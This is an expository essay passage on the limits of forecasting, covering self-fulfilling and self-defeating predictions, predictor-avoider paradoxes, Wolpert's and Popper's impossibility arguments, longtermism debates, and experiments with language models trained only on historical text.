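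People know much less about how long institutions last, but they do know some relevant facts, such as whether a monarchy has an heir or a church is losing members. A superintelligence could use such facts to predict survival over the next few decades better than Gott's rule does. If it had nothing better than the rule for the next thousand years, it would give every 1,000-year-old institution a 50% chance of surviving them. The rule assumes that an institution is observed at a random moment in its existence, but people tend to pick examples because of their age, so it doesn't apply to an institution chosen for its thousandth anniversary.

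## Forecasts that change behaviour, and forecasters that are part of the world

Reflexive forecasts change the outcome they predict once people learn of them. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a traffic service tells drivers that a road is clear, so many may switch to it that it becomes congested. Forecasting an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on when it happens.

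*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem back to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. He thought the same was true of forecasts about society in general. If he was right, even a superintelligence with perfect data couldn't publish accurate forecasts of human affairs.

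### A forecast that stays true after publication

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow. A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction.

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote, and that some voters like to back a winner. The actual share is then

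result = 0.45 + 0.2p

If the pollster announces 50%, the candidate gets 55%, so the forecast is wrong. The forecast is correct only if the result equals the announced share, *p*. Solving p = 0.45 + 0.2p gives p = 0.5625, so if the pollster announces 56.25%, the candidate gets 56.25%.

A self-confirming forecast exists whenever the result is a continuous function of the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A square graph shows why, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the forecast equals the result. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to touch that diagonal.

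Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists but didn't explain how to find it. In the example above, the pollster could find it by trial and error over a series of similar elections. The pollster could announce 50% and see 55%, then announce 55% and see 56%, then announce 56% and see 56.2%. Each error is a fifth of the one before.

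Trial and error fails when people react more strongly. Suppose the self-confirming forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points because supporters become complacent. A forecast of 52% then produces a result of 47%, a forecast of 47% produces 54.5%, and a forecast of 54.5% produces about 43%. Each correction lands further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine learning. If a company keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced, the process is sure to settle only if the model doesn't affect the data too strongly.

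Even a self-confirming forecast can be less informative than a secret one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a simple model of elections in which a confident forecast keeps some of the favourite's supporters at home. If *q* is the favourite's chance of winning when nobody publishes a forecast, and *p* is the published chance, the actual chance is

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × q, where w = 4(p − 0.5)²

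Suppose *q* is 90%. Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers the actual chance to about 64%. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is about 78%. The pollster can honestly publish that figure, but doing so makes the election less certain.

### When reactions jump

The 1954 result depends on continuity, which the philosopher Michael Scriven thought often fails in elections. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) points out that a forecast switches from one winner to the other at 50%, so people may react suddenly at that point.

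Suppose a candidate gets 54% of the vote when a pollster forecasts that she will lose. When the pollster forecasts that she will win, some supporters switch to the underdog and she gets 46%. Any forecast above or below 50% is then wrong. If only 3% of voters switched, she would get 51% after a forecast of victory, so a forecast of 51% would be right. The switch therefore makes a correct forecast impossible only if it is large enough to change the winner.

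The 1954 result seems to apply to large groups more often than some later writers think. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that these writers consider continuity so unrealistic for societies that the result rarely applies. But voters differ in what it takes to change their minds, so thousands of individual jumps at different points add up to a fairly smooth curve. The total jumps mainly when many people react to the same threshold, such as who is ahead.

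*Price as Focal Point* (2026) studies elections in which prediction market prices give a constantly changing public estimate of each candidate's chances. It argues that a price can help bring about the result it predicts only if it becomes common knowledge, so that donors, journalists and campaign staff all know that the others have seen it. A price can also help prevent that result by making the favourite's supporters complacent or by rousing the other side. How strongly people react to the price is hard to measure, because they also see polls, debates and news reports.

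A single person's response to a forecast can switch abruptly between yes and no, and nothing smooths out that change. If someone always does the opposite of what they are told they will do, every yes-or-no forecast announced to them will be wrong.

Perdomo proved that forecasting in probabilities partly solves this problem, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes behaviour. Suppose a contrarian turns left whenever the announced probability of turning left is 50% or less, and turns right otherwise. No single number works, because she always turns left if it is 50% or less and always turns right if it is higher. But the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. The contrarian then turns left half the time, so the forecasts are well calibrated when grouped together as "about 50%".

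These forecasts are useless, though. Each is slightly on the wrong side of 50%, and their average Brier score is 0.26, a little worse than always forecasting 50%. Perdomo's general result has the same weakness, because a forecaster can stay calibrated however people respond, but may explain none of the variation in their behaviour.

### Forecasts that steer

Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied reflexive forecasts under the name performative prediction. Their interest is practical, because many companies use models whose predictions affect the people they are about. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, that person becomes more likely to watch it.

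Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that such a model can become more accurate either by learning what people are like or by steering them into behaving more predictably. A low error rate doesn't show which has happened.

A bank run shows how steering can work. Suppose that if a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a bank will fail, the actual probability becomes

3p² − 2p³

Three forecasts confirm themselves and are therefore perfectly calibrated: 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst of any possible forecast, while the other two score a perfect 0. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce either 0% or 100%. That choice determines whether the bank survives, but the scoring rule does not favour the outcome in which depositors keep their money.

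Perdomo found the same problem in general. A forecast is stable if no alternative would do better on the outcomes that the forecast produced. Calibrated forecasts are stable, but they can also be the worst available when each alternative is judged on the outcomes it would have produced itself, and someone who looks only at the record can't detect this.

Accuracy is sometimes the wrong goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the example of predicting illness in order to prevent it. If a warning leads to successful treatment, the prediction turns out wrong but has served its purpose. A superintelligence that published warnings about the next century could likewise have a poor Brier score because people acted on them.

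A superintelligence could also keep its forecasts secret. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which can't change anything because nobody else hears them. But a forecaster who acts on a private prediction may give it away. Scriven's example is an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer from the refusal that the insurer expects another accident, and may take more care. Scriven advised anyone who can secretly predict an opponent to save that advantage until there is a lot to gain, since using it gives the opponent a reason to change.

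### Can a person always defeat a predictor?

Scriven's main argument was that even secret forecasts can fail. In his argument, a predictor wants to know which of several options a person will choose, but the person cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they get. The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson later called this person the avoider.

If the avoider knows everything the predictor knows and can calculate just as well, the avoider can reach the same conclusion as the predictor and then do something else. So the predictor can't use that information to make a correct prediction, even without announcing it. Predicting the opposite of the first answer doesn't help, because the avoider can work out that reversal too. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, although someone could still explain it afterwards.

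Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations in time. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which includes following the avoider's calculations. The avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculations, which include following the avoider's. The amount of calculation each must do therefore depends on how much the other does, and there may be no amounts of computing power that would let both finish in time.

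If only the predictor finishes calculating, the prediction is right, because the avoider never finds out what it is. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. For any predictor there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape it, and for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough to succeed. Scriven needed to show that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor, and his argument doesn't establish that.

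A simple device can defeat any predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the device beforehand. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a system that must choose 0 or 1 at a fixed time, after the predictor has revealed its forecast. An electronic device that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, will make any forecast wrong, even if the predictor has unlimited computing power and understands the device completely. The predictor could know that revealing 0 would lead to an output of 1, but it still couldn't reveal a correct forecast, because revealing 1 would lead to 0.

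Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism makes the future predictable only for an observer outside the universe. A forecaster inside the universe is part of the chain of causes it is trying to predict. Laplace's imagined intelligence has this problem if it has to tell anyone what it knows.

Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, takes it as a reason to doubt that a Laplacean intelligence could exist. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox is worse than people have recognised and that the existing solutions are inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The disagreement matters less for practical forecasting, because the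 device can counter only a forecast that reaches it, and a superintelligence that kept its forecast sealed could be right every time.

### Two machines that try to predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on prediction that applies even when the forecast is kept secret. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he treated observing, predicting and remembering as processes in which someone sets up a device to consider a yes-or-no question about the world, and the device later gives an answer. A device can "infer" a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, the device can be set up so that it always answers correctly whether the quantity has that value.

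Any such device will fail on some question. For instance, no device can correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?"

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's answers, provided that the setup of one doesn't restrict the setup of the other. Suppose someone asks machine A, "Will B answer yes?" and machine B, "Will A answer no?" A is right when their answers match, and B is right when they differ, so exactly one of them is right every time. If A is right 90% of the time, B is right only 10% of the time.

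The proof holds even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness, and for machines with any amount of computing power. Wolpert also defined a stronger type of device, similar to a computer that can run any other computer's program, and showed that a universe can contain at most one.

The theorem rules out two machines that are each guaranteed to predict the other, but one may still predict the other perfectly. It also allows a superintelligence to be right almost every time about people or machines that can't predict it. Two equally capable machines can both forecast eclipses, because the Moon's position doesn't depend on their forecasts.

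*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) extended the theory to devices that are only probably right. Wolpert found a limit on the product of two devices' error probabilities, which he compared to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. So allowing occasional mistakes doesn't remove the conflict entirely. But neither version of the theory shows how often real decisions resemble the contest between A and B.

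### Processes with no shortcut

An eclipse is easy to forecast partly because astronomers don't have to calculate every moment before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is, in effect, to work through the million steps.

Computer scientists have proved that some calculations can't be made much shorter. Wolfram's claim that this irreducibility is common in nature, including in human behaviour, is much more speculative. Nobody has shown that the history of a society is irreducible, and it isn't clear what a proof would look like.

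Irreducibility also wouldn't prevent all forecasting, because a computer that runs a thousand times faster than the process it simulates can still compute the result in advance. This works for a small part of the world, but a computer inside the world is made of only some of the world's parts, so it almost certainly couldn't simulate every detail of the whole, including itself, faster than events happened.

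A forecaster might not need every detail, however, just as physicists could predict blocks of cells in Rule 110 without tracking every cell. Helbing similarly argues that when many people interact, some variables barely change over the period of interest and others change so fast that a model can treat them as random noise, so only a few variables matter. This may often be true over months or years, but fewer variables stay nearly constant over a thousand years.

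### Two claimed proofs of impossibility

Some papers claim to prove more general limits. *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction* (Kuniavsky, 2012) argues that full prediction of human behaviour is impossible. Its proof uses a game between two shops. Some customers know both prices and buy from the cheaper shop, so each shop wants to undercut the other slightly. Prices must be above a certain limit but can be arbitrarily close to it, so there is no lowest price a shop can choose.

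Kuniavsky shows that this game has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. He then imagines a method that tells every player their best strategy in every game. If both shops know how the method works, at least one will see a better choice than the one it recommends. So no method that always finishes and that the players understand can give everyone their best strategy in every game.

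That proof is about giving advice, but Kuniavsky treats it as being about prediction. Real shopkeepers would choose some price, whether or not it was the best one, and a forecaster could try to predict it from their past behaviour. Centaur, the AI model trained on psychology experiments, predicts many choices that aren't optimal. The game also depends on infinitely divisible money. If the shops had to set prices in whole cents up to some maximum, there would be a lowest allowed price and finitely many options. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players can choose at random.

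In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) makes the narrower claim that an AI can't work out, for every possible chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. He combines the horizon formula for chaotic systems with two results in logic. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of reasoning that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

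The paper only sketches a proof, and the most important step has a gap. Ganguly says that finding the horizon is related to Turing's problem, but he doesn't show how to turn any program into a chaotic system whose horizon would reveal whether the program stops. The conclusion may well be true, since problems that cover every possible system are often unsolvable. Even so, it wouldn't stop an AI from finding its horizon for a particular system, as physicists have done for pinball. It also sets no limit on how long that horizon is.

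Neither paper proves that a superintelligence couldn't forecast human behaviour. The better-supported limits are narrower and depend on whether someone can learn the forecast and wants to defy it.

### Rivals over a thousand years

A single superintelligence surrounded by ordinary people would escape most of these limits if it kept its forecasts to itself, because nobody could reproduce them and deliberately defy them. But over a thousand years, it would eventually have to forecast agents as capable as itself unless it prevented others from catching up, which would be a form of control.

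Some of those agents would have good reasons to be unpredictable. Scriven's example was a nuclear attack. Suppose a defender that puts all its missiles around one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there, but almost none if it spreads them across several cities. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defender guesses the right one half the time, and its chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. If the attacker chooses at random among five, the chance falls to 15%.

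An attacker can leave its choice of target to a quantum device, whose output nobody can predict on the usual understanding of physics. Knowing more about the attacker's thinking won't reveal the target, because the attacker hasn't chosen one. The defender can forecast only the list of possible targets and the probability of each.

Over a long period, a few such choices would defeat a detailed forecast. If rivals made one random choice between two options each century, and each choice had lasting effects, there would be 1,024 possible sequences after a thousand years. With one choice every decade, there would be about 10³⁰. These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because many choices would probably have little lasting effect, but a forecaster would still have to know in advance which ones would matter.

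Rivals also have reasons to be predictable. A country that wants others to sign a treaty has to convince them that it will keep its promises. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies agents that can inspect each other's programs. Such agents can reach self-fulfilling agreements, in which each verifies that an outcome will happen and chooses to make it happen because of that verification. The result may also hold when agents can inspect each other only imperfectly. If advanced AIs could inspect each other, their treaties might be much easier to forecast than treaties between human governments, but their military plans might still be just as hard to predict.

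People might become harder to predict as well. Scriven noted that someone who is trying to avoid being predicted, but can't work out what the predictor knows, could employ observers to find out. In a world with several superintelligences, a person or small country that would otherwise be easy for one to predict could ask another for advice.

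## Whether future knowledge can be predicted

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history is impossible to predict because it depends on discoveries, and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. If he was right, this limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a historian.

Popper's argument appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social science should aim to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was a leading example. According to the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He added what he considered a refutation in the preface.

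### Popper's argument

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that rational or scientific methods can't predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, so no theory of history can forecast events as physics does.

Popper's premise that the growth of knowledge influences history is hard to deny. Anyone who extrapolated world population from the year 1026 would have gone wrong largely because of later discoveries about disease, sanitation and fertiliser. But Popper's case against predicting history depends on one very general prediction, that knowledge will keep growing and keep influencing history, which a thousand years of stagnation would prove wrong.

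Popper thought the premise about knowledge was convincing by itself, but he also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. The full proof is in his later book *The Open Universe*. According to Vaden Masrani's essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950.

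A computer doesn't have the answer to a calculation until it works it out. Suppose it will finish a long calculation on Friday, and on Monday someone asks it to forecast the answer. If it works through the same steps, it will get the answer on Friday, too late for a forecast. It could instead find a shortcut and get the answer on Tuesday, but then it has made the discovery on Tuesday and nothing remains to be discovered on Friday.

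It would be even harder for the computer to forecast its own complete future state. Storing the forecast would change the computer's state, so the forecast would have to include a description of itself.

Popper extended the proof from single predictors to societies. A group of scientists and computers that share their results is a larger predictor, so it can't predict its own future results either. Like Wolpert's theorem about machines that predict each other, Popper's proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum randomness.

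Popper claimed only that nobody can predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He accepted conditional predictions, for example that a sugar tax will reduce sales if nothing else changes.

### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's prophets

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument about concepts. He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody would invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, which makes the forecast pointless.

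In MacIntyre's version of the argument, a forecaster can't predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept without forming the concept, and forming the concept is the invention. This holds however fast the forecaster can calculate. For example, nobody in 1026 could have been asked how likely software was, because nobody had the concept of software.

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), distinguished prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation of how something works, while a prophecy claims to know something that isn't yet knowable because it depends on knowledge nobody has created. Deutsch doesn't think stating a probability turns a prophecy into a prediction. People in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they didn't even consider them unlikely. He also thinks prophecy tends towards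 pessimism, because people can often see a problem before they can see the solution.

Deutsch applied the idea even to astronomy in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He pointed out that the usual forecast that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years assumes that no intelligent life will interfere. People who knew how to alter the Sun might have good reasons to do it, so its colour in the distant future depends partly on politics and economics.

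The same goes, to a small extent, for the eclipse of 7 June 3026. A tiny change to the Moon's orbit today would delay it by an hour. In principle, this would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in five years, though nobody knows a practical way to apply it. Astronomers are surely right to ignore the possibility.

### What a forecaster can still say about discoveries

These arguments rule out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone has made it, but they allow a forecaster to predict that someone will solve a problem, estimate when, or identify which solutions physical law excludes.

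The physicists who planned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, didn't know whether the Higgs boson existed. But they had calculated that without it, or something else that did the same job, their equations for certain particle collisions would give probabilities above 100% at energies the collider could reach. So they could be nearly certain that the collider would find either the Higgs or something stranger. It found the Higgs in 2012.

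*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, makes the same point about nuclear fusion. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful. Governments pay for large experiments because they will probably learn the answer from the results.

Probability theory makes this precise. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and plans an experiment that will move that figure to either 90% or 10%. Her present probability has to equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely each result is:

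P(theory) = Σ P(result) × P(theory | result)

In this case each result must have a 50% chance, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she thought the 90% outcome was more likely, she should already be more than 50% confident in the theory. She can know that she is about to change her mind a great deal, but not in which direction. This is close to Popper's point, and it also applies to a superintelligence that reasons consistently.

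Scientists have sometimes predicted discoveries in much more detail. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered the element, germanium, in 1886, and its atomic weight was about 72.6 and its density about 5.4. This doesn't refute Popper, because Mendeleev predicted only what he had already worked out from his theory. He could not have predicted that engineers would build the first transistor out of germanium in 1947.

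The Turku essay also describes a version of the argument that relies on evidence. Suppose a theory implies that something undiscovered exists. If scientists don't already believe it exists, the argument goes, they can't have enough reason to believe the theory, so they can't be justified in predicting the discovery. That seems too strong, because a theory can have plenty of other support, as Newton's laws did by 1846. That year the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used them and oddities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

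The vaguer a forecast about discoveries is, the more likely it is to be right. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem noted in 1906 that scientific statements in general become less certain as they become more precise. A forecast that medicine in 3026 will cure diseases that are incurable now is very likely to be right, if people are still practising medicine, but it is almost useless to a hospital planner. Forecasts with dates are more useful but have been wrong more often. For example, some forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to win gold at the mathematical olympiad.

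In the thirteenth century the English friar Roger Bacon wrote that people could build ships without rowers, carriages that moved without animals, and flying machines. People built all three some six centuries later. Bacon could predict them without inventing them because he described what they would do, not how they would work. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies better to predicting how an invention will work than to predicting what it will do. But Bacon gave no dates and did not mention the oil, suburbs or air raids that came with these machines. A superintelligence could probably list many more possible machines, but it would still need to know how people would use them.

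Ruling things out is safer, provided the physics is right and complete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. His list of energy sources left out nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about, though he allowed that there might be sources he didn't know of. The law of conservation of energy, which he also relied on, still holds.

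The Turku essay recommends mapping scenarios instead of predicting particular discoveries. It points out that the arguments against predicting science assume that science will change radically, and nobody knows whether it will. Researchers can work out what would follow from several different assumptions about how much science will change and why. This should help people prepare for a wider range of futures. But people have to build the scenarios from concepts they already have, so the scenarios can't include an invention like MacIntyre's wheel. And nobody can score the scenarios unless each one has a probability.

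### Is the conclusion true by definition?

In *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire), David Gordon thinks Popper's second premise is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the phrase means things that people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows them now. Gordon compares this to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

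Gordon agrees with Popper that unexpected discoveries will shape history, and says he would bet on it. But he objects that this conclusion comes from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have established it by logic.

He seems right about the short version of the argument. The longer proof goes further, because it rules out the possibility that a predictor could get its results early by simulating itself. Still, no proof of this kind can show that important things remain to be discovered. Popper's argument works best as the conditional claim that if future discoveries will shape history, nobody can predict the parts of history they shape.

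The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that additions to a science become less valuable as it matures. If he was right, a superintelligence that had already found nearly everything useful could look ahead a thousand years without expecting many surprises from science. But it would have no reliable way to tell whether it had reached that point. In 1894, two years before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, the physicist Albert Michelson said that the main principles of physics were probably in place and that future truths would be found in the sixth decimal place of measurements.

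Gordon also objects that Popper's argument wouldn't refute Marxism even if it were sound. People who can't know everything about the future can still know something about it, and the collapse of capitalism could be one of the things they know, though Gordon doesn't think it is. One could reply that some future discovery might prevent the collapse. That reply applies only to outcomes that a discovery could change, so it doesn't apply to limits such as the speed of light unless the discovery overturns relativity.

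### Laws, trends and the dispute over longtermism

The most heated recent argument about Popper concerns longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. Masrani accuses longtermists of repeating the Marxists' mistake of treating trends as laws. A law of physics holds everywhere and always, so it can support long forecasts, such as the return of Halley's Comet in 2061, but a trend can stop. If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, nobody should expect the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani argues that forecasts of advanced AI that rely on growing computer power make the same mistake.

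Max Daniel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, raised several objections to an earlier essay in Masrani's series. In Masrani's summary, Daniel argued that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2100, so forecasting AI may be harder than forecasting the climate but isn't a different kind of problem. He also argued that all social, economic and technological development is "impossible to predict" in Popper's sense, so if that were a reason to ignore the future, it would also be a reason never to plan anything.

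Daniel's argument is stronger, at least on climate. Future temperatures depend on emissions, which depend on inventions such as cheap solar panels. A climate forecast for 2100 is therefore conditional, the kind of forecast Popper accepted. Masrani's position on climate also shifts. He says climate predictions succeed because of physical laws, but later in the essay, drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, he describes many predictions 80 to 100 years ahead as basically meaningless.

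But his warning about trends is sound. Some longtermists estimate the number of future lives by multiplying, for example, 10,000 centuries by 10 billion lives per century to get 100 trillion. The multiplication is correct, but it isn't evidence that humanity will last a million years or that each century will have 10 billion lives.

Others have looked for something between a universal law of history and a simple trend. *An Apologia for Theoretical History In Memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* (1997) suggests searching for stable combinations of limited laws, each covering only some times and places. Peter Turchin's theory of political instability is roughly of this type. *Popper vs macrohistory*, Sandberg's 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, discussed where Popper's critique goes too far and in what sense studies of the long-run future can be falsifiable. Limited laws would help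 a forecaster only while the conditions behind them lasted, and new knowledge is one thing that changes them.

### Foresight as early invention

Popper's proof applies to a predictor or a society forecasting its own results. It doesn't rule out forecasts of a society's discoveries by an outsider who knows more. A chemistry teacher can usually predict what her pupils will find in next week's experiment because she already knows the answer.

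A superintelligence could foresee human discoveries by making them first. Suppose people left to themselves would find a theory in 2150, and an AI works it out in 2040. From then on, the AI can forecast that people will find it, and the forecast may come true if the AI keeps the theory secret. If it publishes or uses the theory, people won't make the discovery in 2150, because they will already have it.

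Understanding a theory isn't enough to predict when people will discover it. There are infinitely many true theorems, and mathematicians prove only the few that interest them and that someone will pay them to work on. Discovery also depends on luck. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had accidentally contaminated a dish and killed bacteria in it. To predict when penicillin would be discovered, an AI that understood it perfectly in 1900 would still have had to predict this accident, or at least estimate how often such accidents happen and how often anyone notices them.

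Some discoveries also need evidence that nobody has collected yet. A superintelligence could make many mathematical discoveries by thinking alone, but finding out whether there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa requires exploring the moon itself. The AI could speed this up by designing better instruments, but building them and sending them there would still take years.

The AI's own later discoveries are a bigger problem. If it did as much research every year as humans now do in a century, it could do a thousand years' worth of human research in ten years, provided it had all the evidence it needed. But over the next thousand years it would do 100,000 years' worth, and according to Popper's argument, it can't know the results of that research in advance.

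The numbers are invented, and research might run into diminishing returns long before then, but the example shows why greater intelligence helps less with prediction than it seems to. An AI far ahead of people could foresee much of what they would discover by themselves. But if it used its own discoveries to change the world, history would depend less on human discoveries and more on the AI's future ones. It could give honest probabilities for some of those, such as a 70% chance of solving a particular problem within ten years, but not for results it had no concept of.

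To avoid the problem entirely, the AI would have to stop doing research, or stop using the results, and make sure nobody else continued.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers could also use models trained only on old text, such as talkie, to test whether someone could have made a discovery earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to ignore later events is especially unreliable when the later knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

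*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt at the test. The project's developer trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text, and then on physics texts and conversations. Finally, the developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to encourage discovery.

GPT-1900's cutoff date is less strict than its name suggests. The standard model includes some data from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a separately trained version. The physics texts run up to 1905, according to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, on which the developer built the physics reasoning models.

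Those five years matter a lot because Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in December 1900 and Hendrik Lorentz published equations very close to those of special relativity in 1904. A model trained on both starts much nearer to Einstein's 1905 papers than one trained without them. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens written before 1905, so its data include Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but nothing on special relativity or the photon. Its model card reports no test of whether it can discover either.

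Levine and colleagues, who built talkie, suggest similar tests with inventions from after 1930, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. They haven't reported results on any of these. The closest they have come is testing whether models trained on text from before 1931 can write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples.

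Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, even in an unfamiliar notation, but it falls far short of inventing the idea of a general-purpose computer. In mathematics, *Nothing from Something* (2026) examines whether a language model can discover zero.

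No model trained only on old text has clearly reached a major discovery made after that text was written, but these failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the models are small and there isn't much old text to train them on. Llama 3.1, the modern model that Luo and colleagues used as a control, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie and 375 times as many as GPT-1905. The old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

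Success would be hard to interpret too, because a correct answer could come from later text that leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues check historical models for such leaks by asking about events after the models' cutoff, and they treat a correct answer as a sign of a leak. If GPT-1900 wrote down the equations of special relativity, somebody would have to rule out leaks like those in talkie before counting this as a discovery.

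An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference memory can make. It gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of competing explanations and asked which explanation in each pair was the true reinterpretation of the subject. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, a substance once thought to carry light. Another gave two reasons why exploding stars looked fainter than expected in 1998, either that the universe's expansion was speeding up or that dust was in the way. The third was about quasicrystals, materials whose atoms form patterns that never exactly repeat, which the chemist Linus Pauling had tried to explain as ordinary crystals grown together. The other two pairs were constructed for the test.

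The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it was given the real names. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. It still got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognised the algebra, but on the other four pairs it was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials.

The model can't have relied only on remembering history, because it also did much better on the constructed pairs with names (83%) than without them (25%). Ordinary words probably carry hints about which explanation is deeper. Even so, a model that can retell the story of Einstein and Lorentz may be very poor at spotting the next such case, and this test only asked it to choose between two explanations that somebody else had thought of.

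*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes testing systems on the questions they ask instead of the answers they give. A system reads the scientific literature up to some date and proposes research questions, which the method scores against what scientists went on to study. The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which questions look good, but it rewards guessing what scientists would find fashionable and gives no credit for a brilliant question that everyone missed.

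A clear success would require a training set that provably stops in 1911 and a model that derives general relativity, gives reasons for it, and ranks it above the alternatives without help from anyone who knows the answer. Without that ranking, a model that produced a thousand theories could justify only about a 0.1% chance for each, and a physicist who picked out Einstein's would be using hindsight.

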